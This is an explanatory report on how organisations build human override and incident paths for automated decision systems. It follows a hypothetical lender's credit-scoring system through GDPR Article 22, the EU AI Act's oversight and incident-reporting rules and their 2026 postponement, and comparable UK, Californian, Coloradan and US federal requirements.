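# Human Override and Incident Response for Automated Decision Systems: Legal Requirements, Design and Failures

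## What an override path and an incident path consist of

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person or a process, or produces the output on which the decision mainly rests. Banks use such systems to refuse loans, welfare agencies to stop benefits, and delivery platforms to suspend couriers. Some systems learn from data and others follow rules that a programmer wrote, but both kinds make mistakes, so an organisation that runs one needs an override path and an incident path. An override path lets a person intervene in a decision, or in the whole system, and change what happens next. An incident path is the process that runs from the first sign of harm until the organisation has repaired the system and, as far as it can, remedied the harm.

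### The people involved, and an invented lender

A hypothetical lender buys a credit system from a software company and receives 10,000 loan applications a month. The system automatically refuses 3,000 of them without staff review, and 150 of those refusals (5%) are wrong, meaning that the applicant's true circumstances met the lender's own credit policy. The lender does not know this number because wrongly refused applicants go elsewhere, leaving no record that they would have repaid. Loans that it should not have made, by contrast, show up later as arrears.

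The software company is the *provider*, the organisation that develops a system and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The lender is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. Both definitions follow the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence (European Commission, *Article 3*). A lender that commissions a system and puts it into service under its own name is both provider and deployer.

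The applicant is the *affected person*, the person the system makes a decision about. A *reviewer* decides, confirms or reverses individual cases; at the lender, this is a loan officer. A *system supervisor* watches the running system and can stop it; at the lender, this is someone in the risk department who follows refusal rates and has the authority to halt refusals. The word "operator" is best avoided because its meaning varies between sources. In the AI Act, it covers providers, deployers, importers and other organisations. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, uses it in its briefing *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) to mean a trained person with the authority to override the system.

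### Three ways to intervene

A *case override* is a human decision to disregard, change or reverse the system's output in one case. For example, the loan officer grants a loan that the system refused, and the month's other 2,999 refusals stand. A *stop control* is a button or procedure that halts all or part of the system in a *safe state*, a condition in which it does no further harm. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which sets out the AI Act's rules on human oversight, lists the two powers separately, and an organisation can easily have one without the other. A loan officer may have full authority over individual cases but no way to halt the system, and halting the system does not grant a loan to anyone it refused.

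What counts as safe depends on the process. The lender could queue open applications and hold any unsent refusal letters. A halt that let every open application lapse would amount to refusing them all. The lender also needs a *fallback*, the manual or simpler process that takes over during the stop. Here, loan officers would assess applications by hand.

The affected person can request the remaining kind of intervention after the decision. When software alone makes a decision for the purposes of a contract or with the person's consent, Article 22(3) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives that person the right to human intervention, to put their own view and to contest the decision. For consumer loans, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) adds a right to a clear explanation and to a review of both the credit assessment and the decision. Its rules apply from 20 November 2026,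 according to Legal 500's *Consumer Credit Directive II (CCD2)* (2026). After such a review, a loan officer may reverse the refusal, as in a case override. But the review happens only if the applicant knows of the right and uses it, and by then she has already gone without the loan for a while.

Override and incident paths do not make up for a badly designed system. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) treats a frequent need for human intervention as a sign of poor design, and advises against putting such a system into production until its owner has dealt with the risks.

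### Deciding and supervising

Vendors and lawmakers often describe all of these people as a "human in the loop". Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that the phrase conveys almost nothing about what the human can see or do, and that it makes a system seem safe when nobody has shown that it is. They would drop the loop metaphor and ask plainer questions, such as whether the machine acts unless someone stops it or only when someone tells it to.

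Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, keep the old terms but redefine them around much the same question. They define a human as *in* the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. They call this role constitutive and compare it to a gate. A human is *on* the loop if the process produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, change or override them. They call this role corrective and compare it to a switch.

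Whether a person is a gate or a switch depends on what happens when they do nothing. If a loan refusal goes out only after an officer signs it, the officer is a gate, even if signing has become routine. If the refusal goes out at six o'clock unless the officer objects, the officer is a switch. The officer's screen might look identical in both cases, but on a day when the officer is ill, no refusals go out under the first arrangement and all of them go out under the second.

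The timing of a review also affects whom it can help. A supervisor who checks each day's refusals before the lender sends the letters can still help the people in that batch, while one who audits last month's refusals can help only later applicants, unless the lender reopens old cases. Baum and Laux also count limits that a person sets in advance and revises with experience, such as a rule that the system may not refuse anyone whose declared income differs widely from the income on record.

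Baum and Laux argue that a human who supervises an automated system can protect people better than one who takes part in every decision. Read literally, the GDPR's test is whether a decision rested *solely* on automated processing, so a person who clicks "approve" all day may seem enough to comply. The AI Act requires effective oversight by someone with the preparation and the means to step in, which may protect people more than a formal human presence.

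One full-time loan officer at the lender has roughly 150 working hours a month. If the officer acts as a gate for all 3,000 refusals, each gets three minutes. That encourages *nominal review*, human approval by someone without the time, information or authority to decide otherwise, and *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. As a supervisor, the same officer could spend half an hour on each of 300 refusals. A random sample that size would contain about 15 of the 150 wrong ones, perhaps enough to find a common cause and stop it. The other 135 wrongly refused applicants would not benefit unless the lender then looked for them. The EDPS briefing also criticizes sampling because it usually happens after the decision has taken effect and can miss errors that affect people outside the sample.

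The argument holds, but it compares a good switch with a bad gate, and it rests on concepts, not measured outcomes. A neglected switch is no better than a rubber stamp. The EDPS briefing describes one of each, and in both cases the human's place in the causal chain made little difference. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised debts against welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, staff formally had to validate the automated debt notices, but many passed them on without proper review under targets that rewarded volume. In Poland, job centres used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three categories of support. Advisers had the authority to override the category, but they were short of time and training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

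One person can hold both roles, and in a small firm may have to. Baum and Laux regard this as a design problem because someone who helps run a process has less distance from it. Their main remedy is an independent supervisor at another level of the organisation. But adding people can also cause problems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) worked through a hiring system with two designated overseers in *Keeping an Eye on AI* and found a risk that responsibility would fall between the two.

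### From a single case to an incident

An override changes a decision or halts a system. An incident path is needed to find out why the decision was wrong and who else the same fault has harmed. It has six steps. Somebody notices that something is wrong (signal), and somebody works out how serious and widespread it is (assessment). The organisation then limits the harm (containment), tells those who need to know (report), removes the cause (correction), and compensates or reinstates the people it harmed (redress).

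Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a repeating cycle in which overseers monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene. In their example, a radiologist spots a wrong output from an image-reading tool and corrects the report for that patient. A clinical safety officer checks whether such errors form a pattern. The clinical lead then suspends the tool for the affected conditions, informs the hospital's digital team and reports the matter to the vendor. One person can correct a patient's report, but the later steps depend on people with different jobs passing information to each other, and most of the weak points in an incident path lie at those handovers.

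### One wrong refusal, step by step

Suppose one of the lender's 150 applicants has two part-time jobs and declares both salaries. The lender's data feed picks up only the first, so the system counts about half her income and refuses the loan.

The override path fails immediately because nothing brings her file to a loan officer. The EDPS briefing warns that a system will pass unusual cases to a human only if someone has built a mechanism for it, though people tend to assume it will do so anyway. It gives the example of a benefits system that alerts staff when recorded and declared income conflict, a check that would also have caught this application.

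Even with the check in place, an override can still fail at a later step. If the loan officer's screen shows the score and the recorded income but not the applicant's payslips, he has no reason to disagree. If he does disagree, he needs the authority to act on it, which the Polish advisers formally had but sometimes lacked in practice. His decision must also take effect. He changes only the record if the system rescores open files overnight and restores the refusal, or if the refusal letter is already in the post.

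Once a loan applicant receives a rejection letter, her remaining option is to ask for a review. The consumer credit directive requires the lender to tell her that the assessment was based on automated processing, that she has a right to human assessment, and how to contest the result. Most people will not pursue the matter if the letter leaves this out. If she asks for a review, a loan officer may run the application again on the same data feed and get the same answer. He has to look at evidence the system did not have, such as her payslips. If he then grants the loan, that resolves her case but does not fix the data feed, which still omits second salaries.

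The reversed refusal is the signal to start the incident path. Under the EDPS checklist, organisations should record and analyse every override for this reason. The signal is lost if the complaints team marks the case as solved without telling the system supervisor, who is unlikely to notice the fault otherwise. Even if all 150 wrong refusals were new this month, the refusal rate would have risen only from 28.5 to 30 percent, and an ordinary change in who applies could cause the same rise.

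*Assessment* means finding out how many other refusals have the same cause. The lender can do this only if it kept the data the system used for each decision, because a log of outcomes alone will not show that a salary was missing.

For *containment*, the supervisor could stop automatic refusals for applicants who declare more than one employer and send those files to loan officers, or stop all automatic refusals if the system cannot tell such applicants apart. Delay harms more applicants, because the system refuses 100 people a day, five of them wrongly, which adds up to 150 wrongful refusals over a thirty-day month. Containment fails if the supervisor must first persuade a manager responsible for loan volumes, or if no one is free to run the fallback. The checklist calls for "stop-the-line" authority, a formal power to halt the whole system on suspicion of a systemic fault, without fear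 of reprisal.

The *report* goes to the provider, because other lenders may have bought the same faulty system. It may also have to go to an authority, depending partly on whether the event is a "serious incident" under Article 3(49) of the AI Act. With two companies involved, each can easily assume that the other has reported.

*Correction* means repairing the feed and testing the repair on past refusals before automatic decisions resume. An inquiry that only blames the loan officer who first confirmed the refusal will not fix the feed, which is why the EDPS wants failures to lead to root-cause analysis rather than scapegoating.

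*Redress* is the easiest step for an organisation to skip, because most of the people affected do not know they have a claim. The lender has to reassess its old refusals and write to the applicants it wrongly turned away, including those who never complained. Only one applicant has contacted the lender so far, but if the feed caused all 150 wrong refusals each month for six months, 900 people would be affected.

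## Which EU rules require human intervention, and from when

Besides the consumer credit directive, a compliance officer at the lender must consider two EU laws. The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions that any kind of software makes about people without human involvement. The AI Act covers only certain software and uses, but it requires human oversight of these even when a person makes the final decision. Most of its oversight rules do not apply yet, so the officer has to check whether a duty exists and when it starts.

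### Does Article 22 of the GDPR apply?

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing, with no real human involvement, and has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. Automated processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as whether they will repay a loan. The lender's automatic refusals meet all these conditions, and recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

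Most disputes concern the word "solely". The EU's data protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by inventing a human role. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider the relevant data. On that view, a loan refusal would still be solely automated, and so covered by Article 22, if the loan officer had three minutes to review it and no payslips on the screen.

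Although Article 22 speaks of a right, the Court of Justice of the EU treats it as a prohibition that holds whether or not anyone objects. The lender therefore needs an exception before it sends its first automatic refusal, and Article 22(2) offers three:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards;
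- the person has given explicit consent.

An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must provide at least the rights in Article 22(3), including human intervention. Conditions are stricter for sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin, where the organisation needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, again with safeguards.

Consent must be freely given, so it is a poor fit for the lender unless applicants who withhold it can have a loan officer assess them instead. Necessity is harder to judge. At half an hour each, 3,000 refusals a month would take 1,500 hours, or ten full-time loan officers. The 2018 guidelines acknowledge that volume can make routine human involvement impractical, but they also say that automation is not necessary if a less intrusive method would work as well. It is doubtful that the cost of ten salaries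 alone makes automation necessary. A lender that relies on the necessity exception should write down why it could not do the work another way.

#### When the score is already the decision

In *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice addressed a common argument from companies that they only supply a score and somebody else decides. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to meet their payment obligations and sells the results to banks. A woman who was refused a loan after a poor score asked SCHUFA for her data and for the deletion of entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and an outline of its method but withheld the weighting as a trade secret, and argued that its customers made the decisions.

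The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The judges were also concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could not have obtained an explanation of the scoring logic from SCHUFA, and the bank would not have had one to give her.

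The Court set no threshold for "draws strongly", but an organisation can look for evidence in its *override rate*, the share of reviewed outputs that reviewers change. Suppose the lender had a loan officer review every refusal, and the officer confirmed all 3,000. Since 150 of them are wrong, an officer who examined the files properly would have changed some, so an override rate of zero would suggest that the score was determining the outcome. But a low rate alone proves little, because reviewers of a very accurate system would also rarely change its outputs.

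The ruling's reach depends on who calculates the score. If the lender buys scores from a credit agency and follows them almost automatically, the agency needs its own exception under Article 22. If the lender instead runs purchased software on its applicants' data for its own purposes, the question is again whether the loan officer's review is real.

#### The pending change to Article 22

The European Commission has proposed amending Article 22 in the Digital Omnibus, a data law package separate from the amendment to the AI Act. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The proposal would also allow a decision to count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it, making the necessity exception easier to use. That would remove most of the lender's difficulty with the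 ten loan officers.

Member states seem to have accepted the second change more readily than the first. In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the Council's draft appeared to drop the new structure for Article 22. In May, the Council of the EU (2026) circulated a compromise text that describes a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. Recital 38 of that text still states, however, that a decision may be automated even if a human could make it. It adds that a controller with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one.

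None of this is law, and the existing text applies until the Council and the European Parliament agree and the amendment takes effect. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and talks can begin once Parliament has adopted its own, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). Neither that summary nor The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* lists a change to Article 22 among the main points of the Council's position, so it would be unwise to plan on the May wording.

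The package could also weaken Article 22 indirectly, by making evidence harder to get. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* reports that Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec of the European Trade Union Institute applied the proposed amendments to four past workplace cases. They found that employers would have broader grounds to refuse workers access to their own data, for example by arguing that a worker wanted it for an employment dispute. Someone who cannot find out how a system judged them will struggle to show that the judgement was automated. The analysis is hypothetical, and the Commission's proposal may change.

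### Is the system high-risk under the AI Act?

The AI Act's main oversight duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems, so the officer first has to check that the software is an AI system at all. Under the definition in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act, an AI system must infer from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. A simple rule that refuses every applicant whose income is below a fixed amount would probably not qualify, though Article 22 of the GDPR would still cover it. But a rule-based system is not automatically excluded, because the amended Act's list of AI technologies includes expert systems.

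The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out two routes by which an AI system can become high-risk. The product route covers AI that is a product under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, if the product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment. The use route covers the purposes listed in Annex III, in areas such as employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services.

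The 2026 amendment narrowed the product route somewhat by redefining "safety component". AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or user assistance does not perform a safety function merely because it is inside a regulated machine. It may still count as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property.

The lender's system falls under the use route. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview names credit scoring that denies people a loan as a high-risk use. Annex III has an exemption for AI that does only limited work, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for a human assessment. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, and ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* quotes a compliance specialist who singles out credit decisions for that reason. A provider that relies on the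 exemption must document its assessment and register the system.

Adding a loan officer would not change the credit system's high-risk classification because, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains, human involvement cannot alter a system's purpose or area of use under the draft guidelines. This is the main difference from the GDPR, under which genuine human review can take a decision outside Article 22. Under the AI Act, human oversight is a duty that follows from high-risk status. The provider also could not avoid this duty by splitting the system into an income checker, a scoring model and a module that issues refusals, because the guidelines treat them as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person.

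These guidelines are still a draft. The Commission published them on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the legal deadline. A notice in the *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (European Commission, 2026) states that the text is out for comment before adoption. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded gave the end of 2026 as the target for a final version, but none had appeared by early December. The guidelines cover only classification, and Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) note in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that guidance on the compliance duties will follow separately. The lender can still rely on the result, because credit scoring is on the statutory list and its classification does not depend on the draft.

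The officer should also check which role the lender has, because a deployer can become a provider without writing any code. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), a company takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or uses a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose. If the lender's staff asked an ordinary chatbot to assess applicants' creditworthiness, the lender could become responsible for the technical documentation and conformity assessment of a credit-scoring system.

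### What must the oversight make possible?

Article 14 is mainly a rule about design. A provider has to build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under Article 14(4), in the European Commission's consolidated text, the people in charge of oversight must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

1. **Understand and monitor the system.** They need to know its capacities and limits well enough to detect anomalies. At the lender, that includes knowing that the income data may omit a second salary.
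2. **Remain aware of automation bias.** The Act mentions especially systems that produce recommendations for human decisions.
3. **Interpret the output correctly.** A credit score of 540 is of little use to a loan officer who does not know the cut-off or what lowered the score.
4. **Disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system.** This is the case override.
5. **Intervene in the operation or halt it in a safe state.** This is the stop control.

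A buyer can test most of the list in a product demonstration. The lender can ask the software company to show an officer reversing a refusal, and then a supervisor stopping all refusals while open applications wait in a queue. A demonstration cannot show whether loan officers will remain aware of automation bias. The provider can encourage that awareness with warnings and good screen design, but cannot guarantee it.

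Under Article 14(3), the provider can build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. For the lender, the provider might build in the stop control and an alert when declared and recorded incomes differ, then specify in its instructions that a trained officer must examine every alert. The officer can do this only if the lender sets aside enough working hours for it.

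Article 26 sets out the duties of the deployer, here the lender. The lender must use the system according to its instructions, monitor it, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think that normal use presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authority and suspend use. If it identifies a serious incident, it must tell the provider first. A bank already subject to EU rules on internal governance can meet the general monitoring duty by following those rules.

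Article 26's list of what overseers need does not include time. "Support" arguably covers it, but the article sets no staffing ratio, so a lender has to work out for itself how many cases a loan officer can examine properly and be ready to defend that number.

The Act does specify how many people must check the output of one type of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in a crowd against a database. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider two checks disproportionate. A false match in these areas can lead to someone being detained, so the exception removes the safeguard where it may matter most.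 The lender has no comparable duty to have two officers confirm a refusal.

### From when do the duties apply?

Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. Days before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the design requirements and the duties of providers and deployers. The legislators gave late standards and the slow establishment of national authorities as reasons. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026 and leaves this calendar:

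| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 4, on supporting staff's AI literacy | 2 February 2025, amended 27 July 2026 |
| AI Act, Chapter IX, including Article 73 on serious incidents | 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26, for Annex III uses such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26, for products under Annex I, Section A, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

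In December 2026, the AI Act does not require the lender to appoint a system supervisor or have a stop control. The lender must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, but the amended Article 4 does not require any particular level of knowledge. Its binding duties on human intervention come from the GDPR and, since 20 November, from national rules under the consumer credit directive. Other sectors have their own rules. Under the Platform Work Directive, for example, a human must make any decision to suspend a courier's account.

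#### The uncertain position of incident reports

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. It is in Chapter IX, and the amended Article 113, which sets the dates, postpones nothing in that chapter, so read literally, the reporting duty has applied since 2 August 2026. But Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, does not apply to credit scoring until December 2027.

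Article 73 could apply from its original date or only once the rules for classifying systems as high-risk apply. The legislators listed the sections they wanted to postpone and left out Article 73, which suggests that they meant it to start on time. However, a duty on providers of high-risk systems would have little effect before the classification rules apply. Article 111(2) also supports the later date, because it exempts operators of existing high-risk systems from "this Regulation", not just from Chapter III, unless the design changes significantly after the new date. The European Parliament and Council also gave the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on post-market monitoring, another Chapter IX duty, which would be odd if that duty already applied in full.

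The second reading seems better for systems already in use, but no court has confirmed it. A cautious provider will prepare to report now. It cannot count on its customers to tell it about a serious incident, because a deployer's duty to do so under Article 26 does not start until December 2027. The software company should therefore put that duty into its contract with the lender.

#### Systems already on the market

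Under the amended Article 111(2), a high-risk system that is on the market before the new date stays outside the Act even after that date, until its design changes significantly. The exemption depends on when that type and model was first sold. If the software company sold its first copy in 2025, the lender could buy another in 2029 and still have no duties under Articles 14 and 26, provided that the design had stayed the same. A private lender can apparently rely on this exemption indefinitely, but systems intended for public authorities, such as welfare agencies, must comply by 2 August 2030.

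Credit models change often, so the meaning of "significant" matters. The original Act's recital 177 equates a significant change with a "substantial modification". Osborne Clarke's text defines that as a change that the initial conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. An older system never had such an assessment, so there is nothing to compare the change against. Retraining the same model on newer data may not count as significant, but replacing it with one that reads applicants' bank transactions probably would.

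The rule also discourages providers from fixing poor designs, because a provider that rebuilds its product to add proper oversight may lose its exemption.

#### Cars, aircraft and machinery

Even in 2028, Articles 14, 26 and 73 will not apply directly to high-risk AI in products covered by Section B of Annex I, such as cars and aircraft. Only a few provisions of the Act apply to AI in these products, and the Act's requirements are to reach manufacturers through the law of each sector. In aviation, for example, the Commission must take the Act's design requirements into account when it adopts detailed rules on AI safety components.

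The 2026 amendment moved machinery into the same section. The Commission must now add health and safety requirements for AI to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. They have to reflect the design requirements, including Article 14, and the rules on incident reports in Article 73, but not Article 26. A factory may therefore have an AI-controlled press designed for human oversight but no duty under these rules to assign someone to oversee it, although workplace safety law still applies.

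The rules for products that remain in Section A, such as medical devices, could also change. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law protects people at least as well as the Act, and may limit Article 14 in those cases. It cannot use this power to limit Article 26.

#### The missing standards

Article 14 does not specify how quickly a stop control must work or what a reviewer's screen must show. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply these details. Once the EU's Official Journal has listed a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement.

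The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these documents in May 2023. They missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated on 21 October 2026, records that one standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, was published that month. The others were still in development. The published standard may help the software company organise its work, but it does not settle whether a loan officer can oversee the product effectively.

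If the company launches a redesigned credit system in January 2028, it will have to assess the system against Article 14 and declare that it conforms before any lender can use it. If there is still no standard on oversight by then, the company will need its own evidence, such as tests in which loan officers try to find and reverse wrong refusals.

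## What the UK, the US, Canada and other countries require

Outside the EU, the same lender would rarely need a loan officer to act before it sent a refusal. Most other laws allow software to make the decision and require a human to step in only if the applicant asks. These laws differ in what triggers the duty, when the human must act, what the human must be able to do, and what penalties apply to a breach.

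### The UK: from a ban to a right of challenge

The UK kept the EU's Article 22 after Brexit, then replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new articles apply from 5 February 2026 and do not cover earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. An organisation no longer needs contractual necessity, explicit consent or legal authorisation to automate a significant decision, but it does need an ordinary legal basis for using the data. It must also tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, calls this "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*.

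Strict limits remain for sensitive data. A lender whose software reads bank transactions should take care, because payments to a clinic can reveal an illness.

The safeguards apply only when software decides alone, which the Act defines as "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying that test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. A credit score is profiling, so the more weight the score carries, the harder it is to argue that a loan officer was meaningfully involved. The parallel provision for law enforcement, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), has the same test but covers only decisions with an adverse effect. UK courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account but need not follow it, so the position of credit agencies is less certain than in the EU.

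A human must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. A loan officer who reviews refusals after the letters are sent may provide the required safeguard, but the refusals were still solely automated.

On 31 March 2026, the ICO opened a consultation on its draft guidance interpreting these rules, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment* said the final version was expected later in 2026, with a statutory code of practice to follow. Organisations appear to need the guidance, since the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that they apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

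In a report of 14 September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" to make human involvement meaningful. The committee considered that a reviewer must be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that the system's output has not already shaped. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) adds that the reviewer needs permission to act on that view and the practical power to do so in the time available.

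The committee's finding does not change the law. The committee also called for an AI Bill, prior approval of high-risk systems and an independent statutory oversight body, but the government made no commitments by its deadline for replying, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. Article 22D already lets ministers make regulations declaring that a given arrangement does, or does not, count as meaningful involvement, so they could loosen or tighten the test.

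A breach of Articles 22A to 22D can cost up to £17.5 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### California: an opt-out or an appeal

The US has no general federal law on automated decisions by businesses. Federal rules cover only specific areas, such as securities trading, health insurance and vehicle crashes, and any other requirements come from the states. California and Colorado both have rules that businesses must follow from 1 January 2027, but these are based on opposite ideas about what difference a human reviewer makes.

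California's regulations on automated decisions apply when a business uses technology to make a significant decision without human involvement. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), human involvement means that a reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. The regulations cover a business only if it has annual revenue above roughly $28 million, handles the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

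A covered business must normally let people opt out before the decision and have it made by another process. It need not offer this opt-out if it lets them appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the result. The business need not offer either option for some admission and hiring tools that only assess a candidate's ability, if the tools work for that purpose and do not unlawfully discriminate.

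A business like the lender would prefer the appeal because it takes less staff time. Suppose that one person in ten uses whichever right is available, and that each file takes a loan officer half an hour. Under an opt-out, 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants would need a manual assessment, which takes 500 hours a month and more than three full-time officers. Under an appeal, only refused applicants have a reason to come forward, so one officer could review the 300 files in 150 hours. The appeal is worse for applicants in one respect, since they must first be refused and then wait. But an opt-out helps the applicant with two jobs only if she can guess beforehand that the software will miss one of her salaries.

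The California rules would mostly not apply to the lender's loan decisions, because the state privacy act they are based on exempts personal information that falls under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal financial privacy law. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026) points out that Colorado's law covers various kinds of data that California exempts.

### Colorado: duties that a human signature does not remove

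Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision in areas such as lending, employment, housing and insurance. This means the output must be more than a minor factor and must affect the outcome. The law still applies when a person makes the final decision. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) stresses that there is no general exception for human review, even if someone checks every output.

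The hard cases are those in which the software and the reviewer agree. Colorado's Department of Law issued an interim draft of its rules in October. According to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), the draft presumed that the software had materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker had seen an individual score or recommendation and the decision was consistent with it. A company could rebut this by showing, for example, that the reviewer had independently analysed substantial primary evidence. At the public hearing on 26 October, some speakers wanted the test to be whether the decision-maker had actually relied on the software, while others defended the presumption, according to Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026).

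Both sides have a point. Neither agreement alone nor a low override rate is good evidence of whether the output influenced the officer, so the lender would need records of what the officer examined. Under the department's final rules, adopted on 19 November, an output may count as a material influence if the decision-maker reviews it or if it narrows the information they see, as Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) explains.

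After an adverse outcome, the consumer can request "meaningful human review", which the statute defines more fully than the UK or EU legislation does. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and consider the relevant primary evidence available. The reviewer must also understand the output's intended use, material limitations and the main factors behind it, and must not default to the output. The October draft allowed 10 days to acknowledge a request and 45 days to complete the review.

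A company must provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which under the adopted rules depends on factors including the potential harm to the consumer, the cost, technical feasibility and the availability of qualified staff. A company that declines must support its decision with specific evidence, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a consumer privacy group, objects that the law exempts many likely users of such technology and gives individuals no right to sue. The department has said that the law does not bind state and local governments, although the law lists public benefits as a covered area.

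Only the attorney general can enforce the law. A company first gets 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly. The 60-day rule expires in 2030. Colorado's consumer protection act allows civil penalties of up to $20,000 per violation and counts each consumer separately, so ignoring 300 requests for review could in theory cost the lender $6 million. But the legislature set aside only $46,190 for the first year and assumed the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post.

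Enforcement may also start late. The AI company xAI has challenged the law in federal court. Under the court's timetable, as set out in Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has until 17 December, 28 days from the adoption of the rules, to ask for an injunction. The attorney general cannot enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on that motion. The department has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, objects that this statement does not bind the department. A business that delays compliance because of the statement is taking a risk.

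### Rules that governments set for themselves

US federal agencies follow Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It applies stricter rules to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before deployment, train their operators and ensure suitable human oversight and intervention. They must also give affected people access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". The previous administration's memorandum also required agencies to offer an opt-out where practicable, but the current one does not.

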